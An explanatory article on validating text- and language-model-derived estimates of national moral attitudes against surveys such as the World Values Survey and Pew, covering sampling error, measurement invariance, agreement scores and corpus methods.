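# Can moral attitudes estimated from text be validated against cross-national surveys?

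## Surveys, text estimates and what it means to validate one by the other

Moral attitudes are people's judgements about which conduct is acceptable, such as whether divorce, abortion or cheating on taxes can be justified. Social scientists compare these attitudes across countries mainly by survey, putting the same questions to a sample of adults in each country. More recently, researchers in computational linguistics and AI have tried to estimate the same attitudes from books, news and online posts, or from the answers of language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The result is a text-derived estimate, a number for a population's moral attitude obtained without surveying that population.

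Surveys are expensive, they reach some countries rarely or never, and the main cross-national series begin only in 1981. A text-derived estimate that could fill those gaps would be useful, including to AI developers who want a model to reflect the values of a particular public. Researchers therefore check such estimates against surveys where both exist. Close agreement is harder to interpret than it seems, because survey results and text estimates are produced in very different ways.

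### One question, two routes

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a repeated survey of values in national samples. In one question, respondents hear a list of actions, including divorce, and rate each on a 10-point scale from never justifiable to always justifiable. A catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) reproduces the wording.

In spring 2025 the research organisation diaNEOsis put the question to 1,200 people in Greece. Its summary, *World Values Survey* (2026), gives averages of 8 for sex before marriage, 7.4 for divorce, 6.4 for homosexuality, 2.5 for tax evasion and 1.5 for a man beating his wife. Each of these figures is a country-item mean, the average answer of one country's respondents to one survey question.

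Such a mean is simple to calculate, but it leaves out how the answers were spread across the scale. For Malaysia in 2018, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, lists how many people chose each point on the scale for divorce. Of 1,313 respondents, 220 chose 1, 257 chose 6 and 44 chose 10. Adding up all the answers and dividing by 1,313 gives a mean of about 4.6. The matching IHSN entry for Germany covers 1,528 people, of whom 25 did not know or did not answer. Of the other 1,503, 611 chose 10 and 298 chose 5, and the mean is about 7.4. Both means use raw counts, without the weights that survey analysts apply to correct for an unbalanced sample. Germany's mean is the same as Greece's in 2025, but only 96 people in the German sample chose 7, the closest point on the scale to that mean.

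An analyst without a survey could collect Greek newspapers, novels or posts, find the passages that mention divorce, and score how approving the language around the word is. This gives a corpus estimate, which comes directly from a collection of documents. The analyst could instead ask a language model how justifiable Greeks find divorce, or instruct it to answer as a Greek respondent would, and record its answer. This gives an elicited estimate. Both methods produce a number for Greece, but neither guarantees that the number will be near 7.4, or even on a scale from 1 to 10.

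### The surveys that serve as the yardstick

The WVS is the usual choice. According to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, it has collected the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981. Its rounds of fieldwork, called waves, typically last about six years, and the countries taking part change between waves. Greece, for example, joined only in 2017. Ishimova and Klingemann (2020) describe the standard procedure in *World Values Survey 2002*, which documents an earlier Moldovan survey. A national team draws a representative sample of adults, and interviewers usually visit them at home with a common questionnaire. Translators often translate the local version back into English to check it, and a country may leave out at most 12 questions.

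The European Values Study (EVS) also began in 1981 and has run roughly every nine years since. It shares many questions with the WVS, and from 2017 the two organisations divided the work, with the EVS covering Europe and the WVS most of the rest of the world. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German social science archive that holds the European data, lists 59,438 EVS respondents in 36 countries and territories and 97,220 WVS respondents in 66. Ten countries ran both surveys, so the merged file covers 92 countries and territories.

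The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, words its questions about morality differently. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, report answers from 25 countries in early 2025. Respondents said whether each of nine behaviours, including divorce, was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in 10 and through an online panel in Australia. The share calling divorce morally unacceptable ranged from 4% in Sweden to 65% in India, and was 8% in Greece.

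Pew had asked several of the same questions in 22 of these countries about twelve years earlier, and opinion in some of them changed a lot in between. The share of people who call divorce unacceptable fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya and rose from 53% to 65% in India. A text-derived estimate that is right for one year can therefore look badly wrong beside a survey from another, so it is important to know how old the survey data are.

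The newest international WVS data come from wave 7, which closed in April 2024 with a final update that added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Wave 8 launched in January 2024 with a target of more than 80 countries, according to a World Values Survey (2025) call for national investigators. National teams see their data before the public does, which is why the Greek results are already in print. The World Values Survey news list had announced no release of the international file by May 2026, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025, updated October 2026) lists many European countries as starting fieldwork only in 2026 and 2027. A complete file before 2027 looks very unlikely. Anyone comparing many countries today is mostly using answers that people gave between 2017 and 2022.

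All of these surveys are imperfect. Samples miss people, respondents don't always answer candidly, and a question may not measure the same thing in the same way in every group compared (that is, it may lack measurement invariance).

### What a text-derived estimate is an estimate of

In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research that puts survey questions to language models. They found that different methods give different results, and that how one study relates to another is often unclear. Asking what each result is supposed to describe clears up some of that confusion.

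The most ambitious claim is that a text-derived estimate describes what all adults in a country believe, including those who never publish anything. The WVS is designed to measure this, and the estimate would have to capture it to replace a survey.

A corpus, however, records what a population's writers express, and writers are a small and unusual part of any public. They choose their subjects, write for readers and editors, and have more reason to write about a practice when people are arguing about it than when everyone takes it for granted. If Greek newspapers carried mostly stories of bitter divorces, a program could read the tone of those stories perfectly and still produce a figure far below 7.4. The error would come from treating the newspapers' tone as a measure of the Greek public's attitudes.

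When a language model answers a question that names no population, such as whether divorce is justifiable, the answer describes the model under a particular prompt, not the view of some public, such as the one that wrote most of the training text. The answer may resemble a country's opinion without being an estimate of it. Ma and colleagues start from a definition of an attitude that requires an object, an act of evaluating it and an agent who does the evaluating, and they treat the model itself as the agent. They add that a model trained on text from so many people may blend their perspectives instead of holding one viewpoint. Developers also train models further after that first stage, partly to shape how they respond to sensitive questions.

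### What counts as validation

Validating a measure means gathering evidence that it measures what its users think it measures. The most direct evidence is agreement with a criterion, an independent measurement that we already have good reason to trust. For an estimate of how Greeks, Germans and Malaysians regard divorce, the obvious criterion is the countries' mean WVS responses.

Agreement with related measures, which methodologists call convergent validity, also helps validate an estimate. Pew's percentages and the WVS means come from different questions with different answer options, but both concern the acceptability of divorce, so an estimate that tracks one should track the other reasonably well.

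Its counterpart, discriminant validity, gets less attention and is arguably the harder test. A measure of attitudes to divorce should agree more closely with other measures of those attitudes than with things unrelated to divorce. An estimate might track the WVS means across 60 countries but track national income, or the amount of English text each country puts online, just as closely. It may then be measuring wealth, which may happen to correlate with acceptance of divorce. The estimate would still agree with the survey overall, but it would fail in countries where attitudes differ from what wealth would predict, and those are the countries where an analyst learns something new from a survey.

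Johnson (2026) sorts the checks a little differently in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis that builds a test for language models out of WVS questions. The four checks are whether a result seems reasonable on its face, matches other results, contains internal anomalies and fits the hypothesis under test. The first check is the weakest. Anyone could guess that Swedes object to divorce less than Nigerians do, so reproducing that guess is very little evidence that a model's estimates are valid.

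The right way to validate an estimate depends on what it is supposed to describe. An estimate of what writers express should be checked against a careful human reading of a sample of the same documents. A survey is only a related measure, and a gap between it and the estimate could reflect who writes rather than an error in the estimate. If the estimate is a model's answer to a question that named no population, no country's survey can confirm or refute it. Comparing the model's answers with many surveys can still usefully show which publics they most resemble, but this describes the answers without validating them.

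### Two scores and a map

Most studies sum up agreement with one of two scores. The older is the Pearson correlation, written r. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when an analyst plots one against the other. Let xᵢ be the survey value and yᵢ the text-derived value for the i-th case, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

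The numerator grows when cases above average on one measure are also above average on the other. The denominator rescales the result so that r falls between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

The two Greek surveys of 2025 provide a small example. The WVS means for divorce, homosexuality and abortion were 7.4, 6.4 and 6.3. In the Pew survey, 8%, 30% and 31% of respondents called them unacceptable. The correlation is −0.999, negative because one survey measures approval and the other disapproval. It is nearly worthless as evidence because three points can easily fall close to a line.

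Because r ignores the units of both measures, an analyst can use it to compare a tone score from newspapers with a 10-point survey scale. For the same reason, r does not detect errors of level, and would still be 1 if the estimates were exactly two points too high for every country. The value of r also depends on what counts as a case. A pooled correlation uses all pairs of countries and questions at once, while a within-item correlation uses the countries for one question at a time, and the two can differ widely for the same data.

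The alignment score compares whole distributions of answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, who take it from earlier work by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compute it for each question as

alignment = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

and then average over questions. N is the number of answer options. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least work that would turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Dividing by N − 1, the distance from one end of the scale to the other, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

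Suppose that a question has four options, that survey respondents divide 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across them, and that a model gives 0%, 20%, 40% and 40%. The model's share is 10 percentage points too low on the first option and 10 points too high on the third. Moving 0.1 of the answers two steps, from the third option to the first, would match the survey, so WD is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Dividing by 3 gives 0.067, and the alignment score is 1 − 0.067, or about 0.93.

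Such scores can sound closer to perfect than they are, because even two publics that disagree strongly can score 0.69. The mean German and Malaysian answers on divorce differ by 2.76 points. German answers are higher throughout the distribution, so WD equals the difference between the means, and the score is 1 − 2.76/9, or 0.69. A score of 0 would require everyone in one country to choose "never" and everyone in the other to choose "always".

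Liu and colleagues asked language models to write out the percentage of answers that each option would receive on 144 WVS questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.83 against the answers of Chinese respondents when the prompt named no country, and 0.90 when the prompt told it to answer as a person from China. Only the second score tests an estimate of Chinese opinion, because the first measures how close the model's default answers happen to be to that opinion.

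Some researchers compare value profiles instead of single questions, often using the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from WVS and EVS data. The map condenses ten survey questions into two axes. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, national pride and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security above all, to self-expression values, which go with tolerance, trust and political participation. The Nordic countries lie towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends, and Russia combines secular-rational with survival values. Most of Latin America combines traditional with self-expression values, while Morocco and Zimbabwe lie towards the traditional and survival ends.

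Researchers can also place a language model on the map by asking it the ten questions and applying the same formula. Johnson did this for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and plotted six points, one for each combination of two model sizes and three ways of estimating the answers. The map is better suited to broad comparisons than to checks on particular moral questions. A country's position depends partly on views on abortion and homosexuality but not on views on divorce, so a model could have exactly the same position as Greece and still be wrong about Greece's 7.4 for divorce.

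## How far the surveys themselves can be trusted as a yardstick

The finding that Greeks rate divorce at 7.4 out of 10 on average depends on how a survey team chose respondents, translated the question, persuaded people to answer and averaged their answers. Random errors at these steps shrink as the sample grows, but bias does not, because it shifts a whole country's answers in one direction. If bias had made the Greek mean half a point too high, a text-derived estimate that matched Greek opinion exactly would appear half a point too low.

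### From questionnaire to country-item mean

Survey teams often sample places before they sample people. The World Values Survey's *WV6 Results By Country* (2018), which documents the sixth wave, describes a national survey whose team drew clusters of city blocks at random and then picked 20 households in each. Within a household, interviewers used the recent-birthday method, which usually means asking for the adult who had the most recent birthday. This stops them from questioning whoever opens the door.

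The sampling error of a mean is easy to work out. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between a random sample's mean and the true population mean, is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With a standard deviation of 3 points and 1,200 respondents,

SE = 3 / √1,200 ≈ 0.09

and about 95% of samples would give a mean within 0.17 points of the true one. Clustering makes this somewhat worse, since neighbours tend to resemble each other. Pew Research Center's *Survey Methods* (2014) gives a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points for its 800 respondents in Chile, where a simple random sample of that size would give 3.5. With the same loss of precision, the 0.17 points would become about 0.25. Germany and Malaysia were almost 2.8 points apart on divorce, so sampling error cannot explain a gap like that.

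People who are never at home or who refuse to take part are a bigger problem, which weighting only partly corrects. In the wave 6 survey described above, the team compared its sample with national population figures and used weights to adjust for the differences. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults have degrees and rate divorce at 8 on average, while the other 70% rate it at 6. The true mean is 6.6. If half the respondents are graduates, the sample mean is 7.0, and weighting the groups back to 30% and 70% restores 6.6. But if the non-graduates who agreed to an interview are more liberal than those who refused, and average 6.5, the weighted mean is 6.95. That error is four times the standard error, and researchers can't detect it from the data.

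Translation can shift the answers of everyone surveyed in a given language. "Justifiable" may have no exact equivalent, and a translator might choose a word closer to "excusable" or to "lawful". Translating the questionnaire back into English, as many WVS teams do, will catch a wrong word more readily than a difference in tone.

A stranger usually conducts the WVS interview in the respondent's home. Some people give the answer they think will make a good impression, which survey researchers call socially desirable responding. A man who privately accepts homosexuality may say it is "never justifiable" in a country where acceptance could get him into trouble, and a man who privately objects may keep quiet about it in a country where objecting looks bigoted. If both happen, answers in each country shift towards the local norm, and the survey exaggerates the difference between the two countries.

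National habits in using a scale can also distort comparisons between countries. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, gives an example with a four-point agreement scale. Two publics with equally favourable views should both average about 3.5. If people in one country favour the ends of the scale and people in the other avoid them, the averages could approach 4 and 3. An analyst would then see a one-point difference, a third of the range, between publics that agree.

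Survey answers are also hard to compare across countries because people tend to judge themselves against those around them. Someone who is fairly devout by Swedish standards may call herself very religious, while an equally devout Egyptian may not. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. It tends to shrink apparent differences between countries. Socially desirable answers probably widen them, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. The reference-group effect should be weaker for a question about whether divorce is justifiable than for one about the respondent's own character.

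Missing answers hardly affect the result for divorce in Germany, where 25 of 1,528 people gave no answer. Even if all 25 would have chosen 1, the mean would fall by only 0.1. Missing answers matter more when many people skip a question, which is likely with sensitive ones. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten language models and set aside eight that at least one model would not answer. Four of those eight were also among the questions that human respondents most often left blank.

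A national team can also leave a question out. The 55 countries and 19 moral topics in wave 7 should give 1,045 country-item means, but Ramezani and Xu (2023) had only 1,028 in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*. The 17 gaps are few but unlikely to be random, because questions about homosexuality or casual sex are hardest to ask where nearly everyone condemns them. A comparison may therefore lose some of its most extreme cases.

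### How many people Pew interviewed in 2013

Ramezani and Xu also used Pew's 2013 survey of moral attitudes in 40 countries, which covered eight topics including contraception and divorce. They wrongly state that 100 people from each country took part and that Pew asked the questions in English, and later papers on language models have repeated these errors.

Pew interviewed about 1,000 people per country. Sterbenz, in *These Charts Show How The World Feels About 8 Moral Issues*, gives the total as 40,117 respondents in 40 countries. The smaller samples include Chile's, with 800 people interviewed in Spanish, while in Egypt Pew interviewed 1,000 people in Arabic. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey Methods* (2013), the spring interviews used national samples and took place by telephone or face to face. The Indian fieldwork came months later, from December 2013 to January 2014. Pew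 Research Center's *India Survey Methods* (2014) reports 2,464 face-to-face interviews in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Telugu, Odia and other languages.

The figure of 100 may come from misreading the "total" column in Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014), which shows 100% for each country. The error makes the survey look much weaker than it is. With 100 respondents, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points even in a simple random sample. An English-only survey would also have missed most Egyptians and Chileans. The mistake does not change Ramezani and Xu's correlations, which do not depend on the sample size they state.

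Their scoring of Pew's answers can also hide differences between countries. They counted "morally unacceptable" as −1, "not a moral issue" as 0 and "morally acceptable" as 1, and averaged the answers. A country where half the public calls contraception acceptable and half says it is not a moral issue scores 0.5. So does a country where 75% call it acceptable and 25% call it unacceptable, even though nobody in the first country condemns it.

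### Testing whether a question works the same way everywhere

Methodologists have a formal way to look for some of these biases when a survey includes several questions on one subject. They assume that the answers reflect an underlying attitude that nobody observes directly. In the multi-group factor model, the answer of person i in country g to question j is

yᵢⱼg = τⱼg + λⱼg · ηᵢg + εᵢⱼg

Here η is the person's underlying attitude, such as acceptance of personal choice in sexual and family matters. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero, and ε is random error.

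Measurement invariance comes in three levels. Sokolov's supplementary material sets them out as follows:

- Configural invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same attitude in every country. It fails if, for example, answers about abortion go with answers about divorce in one country but have nothing to do with them in another.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit difference in attitude produces the same difference in answers everywhere. Researchers can then compare how the attitude relates to age or income in different countries.
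- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. This is the level that comparisons of national averages need.

Averaging the equation over a country's respondents removes the random error and leaves a mean of τ + λη̄, where η̄ is the country's average attitude. Suppose η̄ is 2 and the loading λ for divorce is 1 in two countries, but a harsher translation lowers the intercept τ from 5 to 4 in one of them. The means are then 7 and 6, and the difference comes entirely from the translation.

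If the survey also asks about abortion and homosexuality, the analyst can see that divorce scores a point lower in the second country than the other two answers would predict. The test depends on this sort of inconsistency. If all three scores were a point lower because people in that country are generally reluctant to say they approve of such things, the shift would appear in the model as a real difference in attitude. A scale can therefore pass the test and still carry a national bias that affects all its questions alike.

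Requiring loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal across dozens of countries is a strict test. A newer method, approximate Bayesian invariance, allows them to differ slightly. In one common setting, the researcher first assumes that 95% of the differences between countries lie within about 0.2 units of zero, then checks whether this model fits the data.

### The dispute over the WVS value scales

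Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, examined the two axes of the cultural map and Christian Welzel's two newer scales, which measure secular and emancipative values. They found little evidence that the map's axes describe consistent orientations in people's answers. Welzel's scales did better, but none of the scales seemed very comparable except among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies.

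The emancipative values scale combines twelve questions about personal autonomy, reproductive choice, gender equality and the people's say in public affairs. One test of the scale covered only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, and three of those had only one country each. Sokolov repeated the test with all ten. In every zone at least one question had a loading that was negative, very low or indistinguishable from zero, and the scale failed even the configural test.

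Welzel and Ronald Inglehart replied to such criticism in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that the scales describe societies, not individual personalities, so a weak pattern among individuals does not discredit a strong one among countries. They would judge a scale by how well it predicts outcomes such as economic development and the quality of institutions. Sokolov quotes their estimate that the scales account for 60% to 80% of the differences between about 100 countries on such measures.

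Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that a scale may fail an invariance test only because a country's average lies close to one end, even if people everywhere understand the questions in the same way. Answers near a fixed end have little room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country with a mean of 5.5 can have a standard deviation as high as 4.5. At a mean of 1.5, the Greek average for a man beating his wife, it cannot exceed 2.1. Less variation generally means weaker correlations between questions, and hence lower loadings.

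Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) rejected the argument in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They pointed out that factor models designed for answers in ordered categories can recover strong relationships between questions even when most answers cluster at one end of the scale. They also found the appeal to external linkages circular, because anyone who correlates a country's score with its level of democracy has already assumed that the scores are comparable. In two worked examples, violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions.

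Neither side has changed its position. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restated the arithmetic argument and offered a mathematical proof of it. *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024) applied a similar analysis to attitudes toward sexual emancipation and attributed the differences between countries almost entirely to how widely the answers spread.

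Welzel and his colleagues are right that a failed test is weak evidence that people misunderstood the questions, but this doesn't show that the scores are comparable, and a yardstick needs positive evidence that they are. Sokolov gives a further reason to distrust external linkages. If a national response style or a poor translation shifts two sets of answers in the same direction, the countries' averages on both will correlate more strongly than the attitudes do. In his simulation, under fairly realistic conditions, such shared error could make the correlation between country averages twice as large as the one among individuals.

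Researchers who place a language model on the cultural map therefore rely on axes whose meaning is disputed. A model's answers to ten questions can place it near Sweden, but it is much less certain that the two axes measure the same values in Morocco as in Sweden.

### What survives for single questions

Much of the work on text-derived estimates compares answers to one question at a time, so a failure of the twelve-question scale does not necessarily invalidate those comparisons. But a single question has no related questions to check it against, and Sokolov, following earlier methodological work, notes that its equivalence across countries "cannot be tested but must be assumed".

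The WVS items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, which are among the most important questions here, make up the reproductive choice part of Welzel's scale. Sokolov found that these three items met the approximate versions of metric and scalar invariance across all WVS countries. This is the best available evidence that a difference of several points on one of them, such as the one between Germany and Malaysia on divorce, is real. The result does not extend to the other topics on the list, such as cheating on taxes and suicide. It also does not rule out that people in some countries are more reluctant to express approval, which would lower all three answers there.

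Large gaps between countries deserve much more trust than small ones. It seems implausible that survey bias could account for the gap of nearly 3 points between Germany and Malaysia. But a bias of 0.3 points is easy to imagine, so the German and Greek publics may hold different views even though both have a mean of 7.4. If a text-derived estimate put Greece slightly above Germany, we couldn't tell from the surveys whether it was wrong.

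Switching to another survey only partly solves the problem. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because earlier studies had found metric invariance for its main set of questions on values. Metric invariance supports comparing how values relate to each other or to education, but it is not enough on its own to support comparing national means. The survey's eleventh round reached 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, which leaves out most of the world.

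### What error in both measures does to a correlation

A text-derived estimate contains errors of its own, and random error on either side pulls a correlation towards zero. The usual correction uses reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences instead of error. If the true correlation is r and the two reliabilities are Rₓ and Rᵧ, the correlation to expect in the data is

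r_observed = r × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, even a perfect relation between the attitudes they measure will appear as a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 between text and survey estimates might therefore mean that both track the same attitudes and that measurement error explains the rest of the gap.

Researchers could use this formula to explain away a disappointing result, so the source of the reliability figure matters. If sampling error were the only error, country-item means would be very reliable. If countries' true means have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each has a standard error of 0.09, the reliability is 1.5² / (1.5² + 0.09²), or more than 0.99. For reliability to fall to 0.8, most of the error would have to come from national biases of the kind described above, and nobody knows their size well.

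Some published figures are lower. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, repeatedly resampled the WVS answers within a country and compared the shares of people in favour of various topics. The correlations between resamples ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Samples of a thousand or more people should agree far more closely than that, so these figures probably reflect small samples and are a poor guide to the reliability of a full national survey.

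The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. When they correlate, say at rₑ, a second term appears:

r_observed = r × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ) + rₑ × √((1 − Rₓ) × (1 − Rᵧ))

With the same reliabilities and errors that correlate at 0.5, the extra term is 0.12. Measures of two unrelated things would then correlate at 0.12, and dividing by 0.75 to correct for unreliability would make the error larger. Sokolov found a modest effect in real data, where the correlation between countries' acceptance of reproductive choice and their citizens' willingness to fight for their country went from −0.499 with raw means to −0.443 after adjusting for measurement error in acceptance of reproductive choice.

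### When two surveys of morality disagree

Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a sharper disagreement while studying AI models that interpret images. They showed the models pictures of the same person in different settings and asked what values the person held. To compare the replies with what people in the corresponding countries report about themselves, they used both wave 7 of the WVS and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2), a psychological test that measures concern for six moral "foundations", such as care and loyalty.

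The WVS has no scores for moral foundations, so Howard and colleagues constructed some. Three language models sorted 239 WVS questions by foundation, and the researchers kept the 88 on which at least two models agreed. They then correlated the resulting country scores with MFQ-2 scores in the 15 countries both datasets cover.

| Foundation | WVS questions | Correlation with MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 17 | 0.89 |
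| Loyalty | 15 | 0.86 |
| Sanctity | 24 | 0.85 |
| Proportionality | 10 | −0.04 |
| Equality | 12 | −0.18 |
| Care | 10 | −0.52 |

Countries that scored higher on care by the WVS questions tended to score lower by the MFQ-2. With only 15 countries, the correlation is imprecise, with a conventional 95% interval from about −0.82 to −0.01. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with both sets of questions measuring the same thing.

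Howard and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how they sorted the questions, and they drop the three foundations that failed. That is a sensible precaution, but the sorting was not careless, since human annotators largely agreed with the models' labels. The ten questions therefore appear to concern care, yet they rank countries quite differently from a test designed to measure it. One likely reason is that countries differ much less on care, equality and proportionality than on the other three foundations, as earlier research with the MFQ-2 found. Where real differences are small, translation, response styles and people's comparisons of themselves with their neighbours can easily determine the order. The MFQ-2 samples are also small, averaging about 240 people per country, and unweighted.

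The foundations may not be organised in the same way everywhere. Mohammad Atari and Jonathan Haidt report in the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* that the six foundations form two clusters in the United States but only one in Morocco. The British team has added the whole MFQ-2 to its WVS questionnaire. Because the same people answer both, researchers can at least rule out differences between samples as the cause of a mismatch between the two in Britain.

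The choice of survey also changed which AI model ranked first, even for the three foundations on which the surveys agree. When the person's country varied across the pictures, Qwen3.6-27B ranked first of the six models against the MFQ-2, with an average rank correlation of 0.73, but its correlation with the WVS was only 0.18. LLaVA-v1.6 ranked first against the WVS, with a correlation of 0.50, but scored 0.09 against the MFQ-2. The surveys cover different sets of countries, which may account for part of the reversal.

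## Moral attitudes estimated from collections of text

Very few of the people whose writing goes into a corpus estimate have rated divorce from 1 to 10, so an analyst has to derive a number from their writing. The main methods are counting moral words, measuring where a word lies between moral opposites, training a program on examples that people have labelled, and mapping which words people associate with each other.

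Several of these methods measure moral salience, which is how far people treat a topic as a moral matter, rather than whether they approve of it. Divorce probably seldom comes up as a moral question in Sweden, where only 4% of people call it unacceptable, and it may come up just as seldom in a country where everyone condemns it. Moral talk about divorce is likely to be most common where people disagree, and those countries would have averages near the middle of the WVS scale. Even a perfect measure of moral salience could therefore be useless for estimating a country's average answer to a survey question.

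### Counting words from a moral dictionary

The oldest of these methods needs only a collection of text and a list of words. Most lists follow moral foundations theory, which in its original form sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The six foundations of the MFQ-2 come from a later revision that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2021) describes the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, which has 295 words and word stems. The dictionary has separate lists of virtues and vices for each foundation, such as "justice" and "injustice" for fairness.

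A program counts how often the words on each list occur and divides by the total number of words. Someone who writes 1,200 words on Facebook, 12 of them from the care lists, gets a care score of 1%. The program can calculate a rate for each foundation from the text of a person, a newspaper or a whole country's posts.

Such a rate does not measure what the writer approves of. "Denying her a divorce was an injustice" and "her divorce was an injustice to the children" each contain one fairness-vice word. The two writers disagree about the divorce, but the program gives them the same count. Separate lists for virtues and vices don't solve this, because they classify the word and not the writer's opinion of the topic.

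Counting words also misses moral statements that use no listed word, such as "I could never look at him again after what he did". It also counts listed words when they have nothing to do with morality. "Security" is on the care list, so a post about airport security raises its author's care score. The original dictionary has only about 32 entries per category. A later version has 204, so it misses fewer moral statements but can produce more false matches.

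When the dictionary's creators first applied it, they found that liberal and conservative preachers in the United States used different amounts of moral language. Later replications only partly supported this result, and Kennedy and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the dictionary's validity. *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* points to two further weaknesses. A small group of experts chose the words, and each word is either in a category or not, even if its moral force depends on context. For the extended dictionary, more than 500 people marked moral passages in news articles, and each of its 3,270 words has a probability of appearing in such a passage. These probabilities are a better guide to moral salience, but they don't show which side a writer takes.

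### Placing a word between moral opposites

Researchers can use word embeddings to measure a word's associations without listing every moral word in advance. An embedding gives each word in a corpus a set of coordinates, often 300 per word. A program called word2vec adjusts the coordinates until it can predict words in the text from their neighbours. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, even if they never occur in the same sentence.

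Directions in this space can carry meaning too. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, build an axis from pairs of opposites, such as "man" and "woman" or "rich" and "poor". For a moral axis, an analyst could use "good" and "bad", "right" and "wrong", and "moral" and "immoral". If **a**ₚ and **b**ₚ are the coordinates of the two words in pair p, and there are n pairs, the axis is the average difference

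**d** = (1/n) Σ (**a**ₚ − **b**ₚ)

and the position of a word **w** on it is

score(w) = (**w** · **d**) / (‖**w**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The score lies between −1 and 1.

In a toy example with two coordinates, if "good" is (1, 0) and "bad" is (0, 1), the axis is (1, −1), with a length of about 1.41. If "divorce" is at (0.6, 0.8), its score is (0.6 − 0.8)/1.41, or −0.14, slightly on the bad side. A word at (0.8, 0.6) would score +0.14. To compare countries, the analyst trains a separate embedding on each country's text and repeats the calculation.

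Kozlowski and colleagues point out that a word changes position only when people write about it differently, so the score, unlike a word count, doesn't rise just because people mention a topic more often. That makes the method attractive for long historical collections, in which the mix of books changes from decade to decade.

But the words that occur near a word are only loosely related to whether people morally approve of what it describes. "Earthquake" probably lies on the bad side of the axis, though people don't consider earthquakes immoral. "Divorce" may lie there because it occurs near "bitter", "custody" and "court", even in the writing of people who think it entirely justifiable. An embedding also gives each word one position for the whole corpus, so if half the writers praise divorce and half condemn it, the position doesn't show that they disagree.

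A few unusual documents can greatly shift a rare word's position in an embedding. Kozlowski and colleagues propose checking for this by resampling. The analyst draws 20 new collections at random from the original documents, trains an embedding on each, and drops the lowest and highest scores to get a 90% interval. This interval covers only the instability that comes from having a limited number of documents, not the possibility that the documents don't represent the population being studied.

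### Training a classifier on labelled text

A classifier is a program that learns from examples which label to give a text. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) describe how they built one in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. They began with about 7,000 Facebook posts, half drawn at random and half drawn from posts whose wording resembled the Moral Foundations Dictionary, because a random selection alone would have contained very few moral posts. At least three trained research assistants judged whether each post was moral and, if so, which of ten virtues and vices it expressed, and the majority decided each label.

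The team then adapted BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict these labels. They trained it first on about 35,000 labelled tweets and then on the Facebook posts. To check the results, they divided the posts into ten parts and tested each part with a model trained on the other nine. They then labelled the full collection of 111,886 posts by a vote of the ten resulting models. Unlike a dictionary, a classifier like this can tell airport security from the security of a child, because BERT uses the context in which a word appears.

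People often disagree about what counts as moral, which limits how good a classifier trained on their labels can be. On the basic question of whether a Facebook post was moral, the assistants' agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which corresponds to giving the same answer about 80% of the time. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement is not very high.

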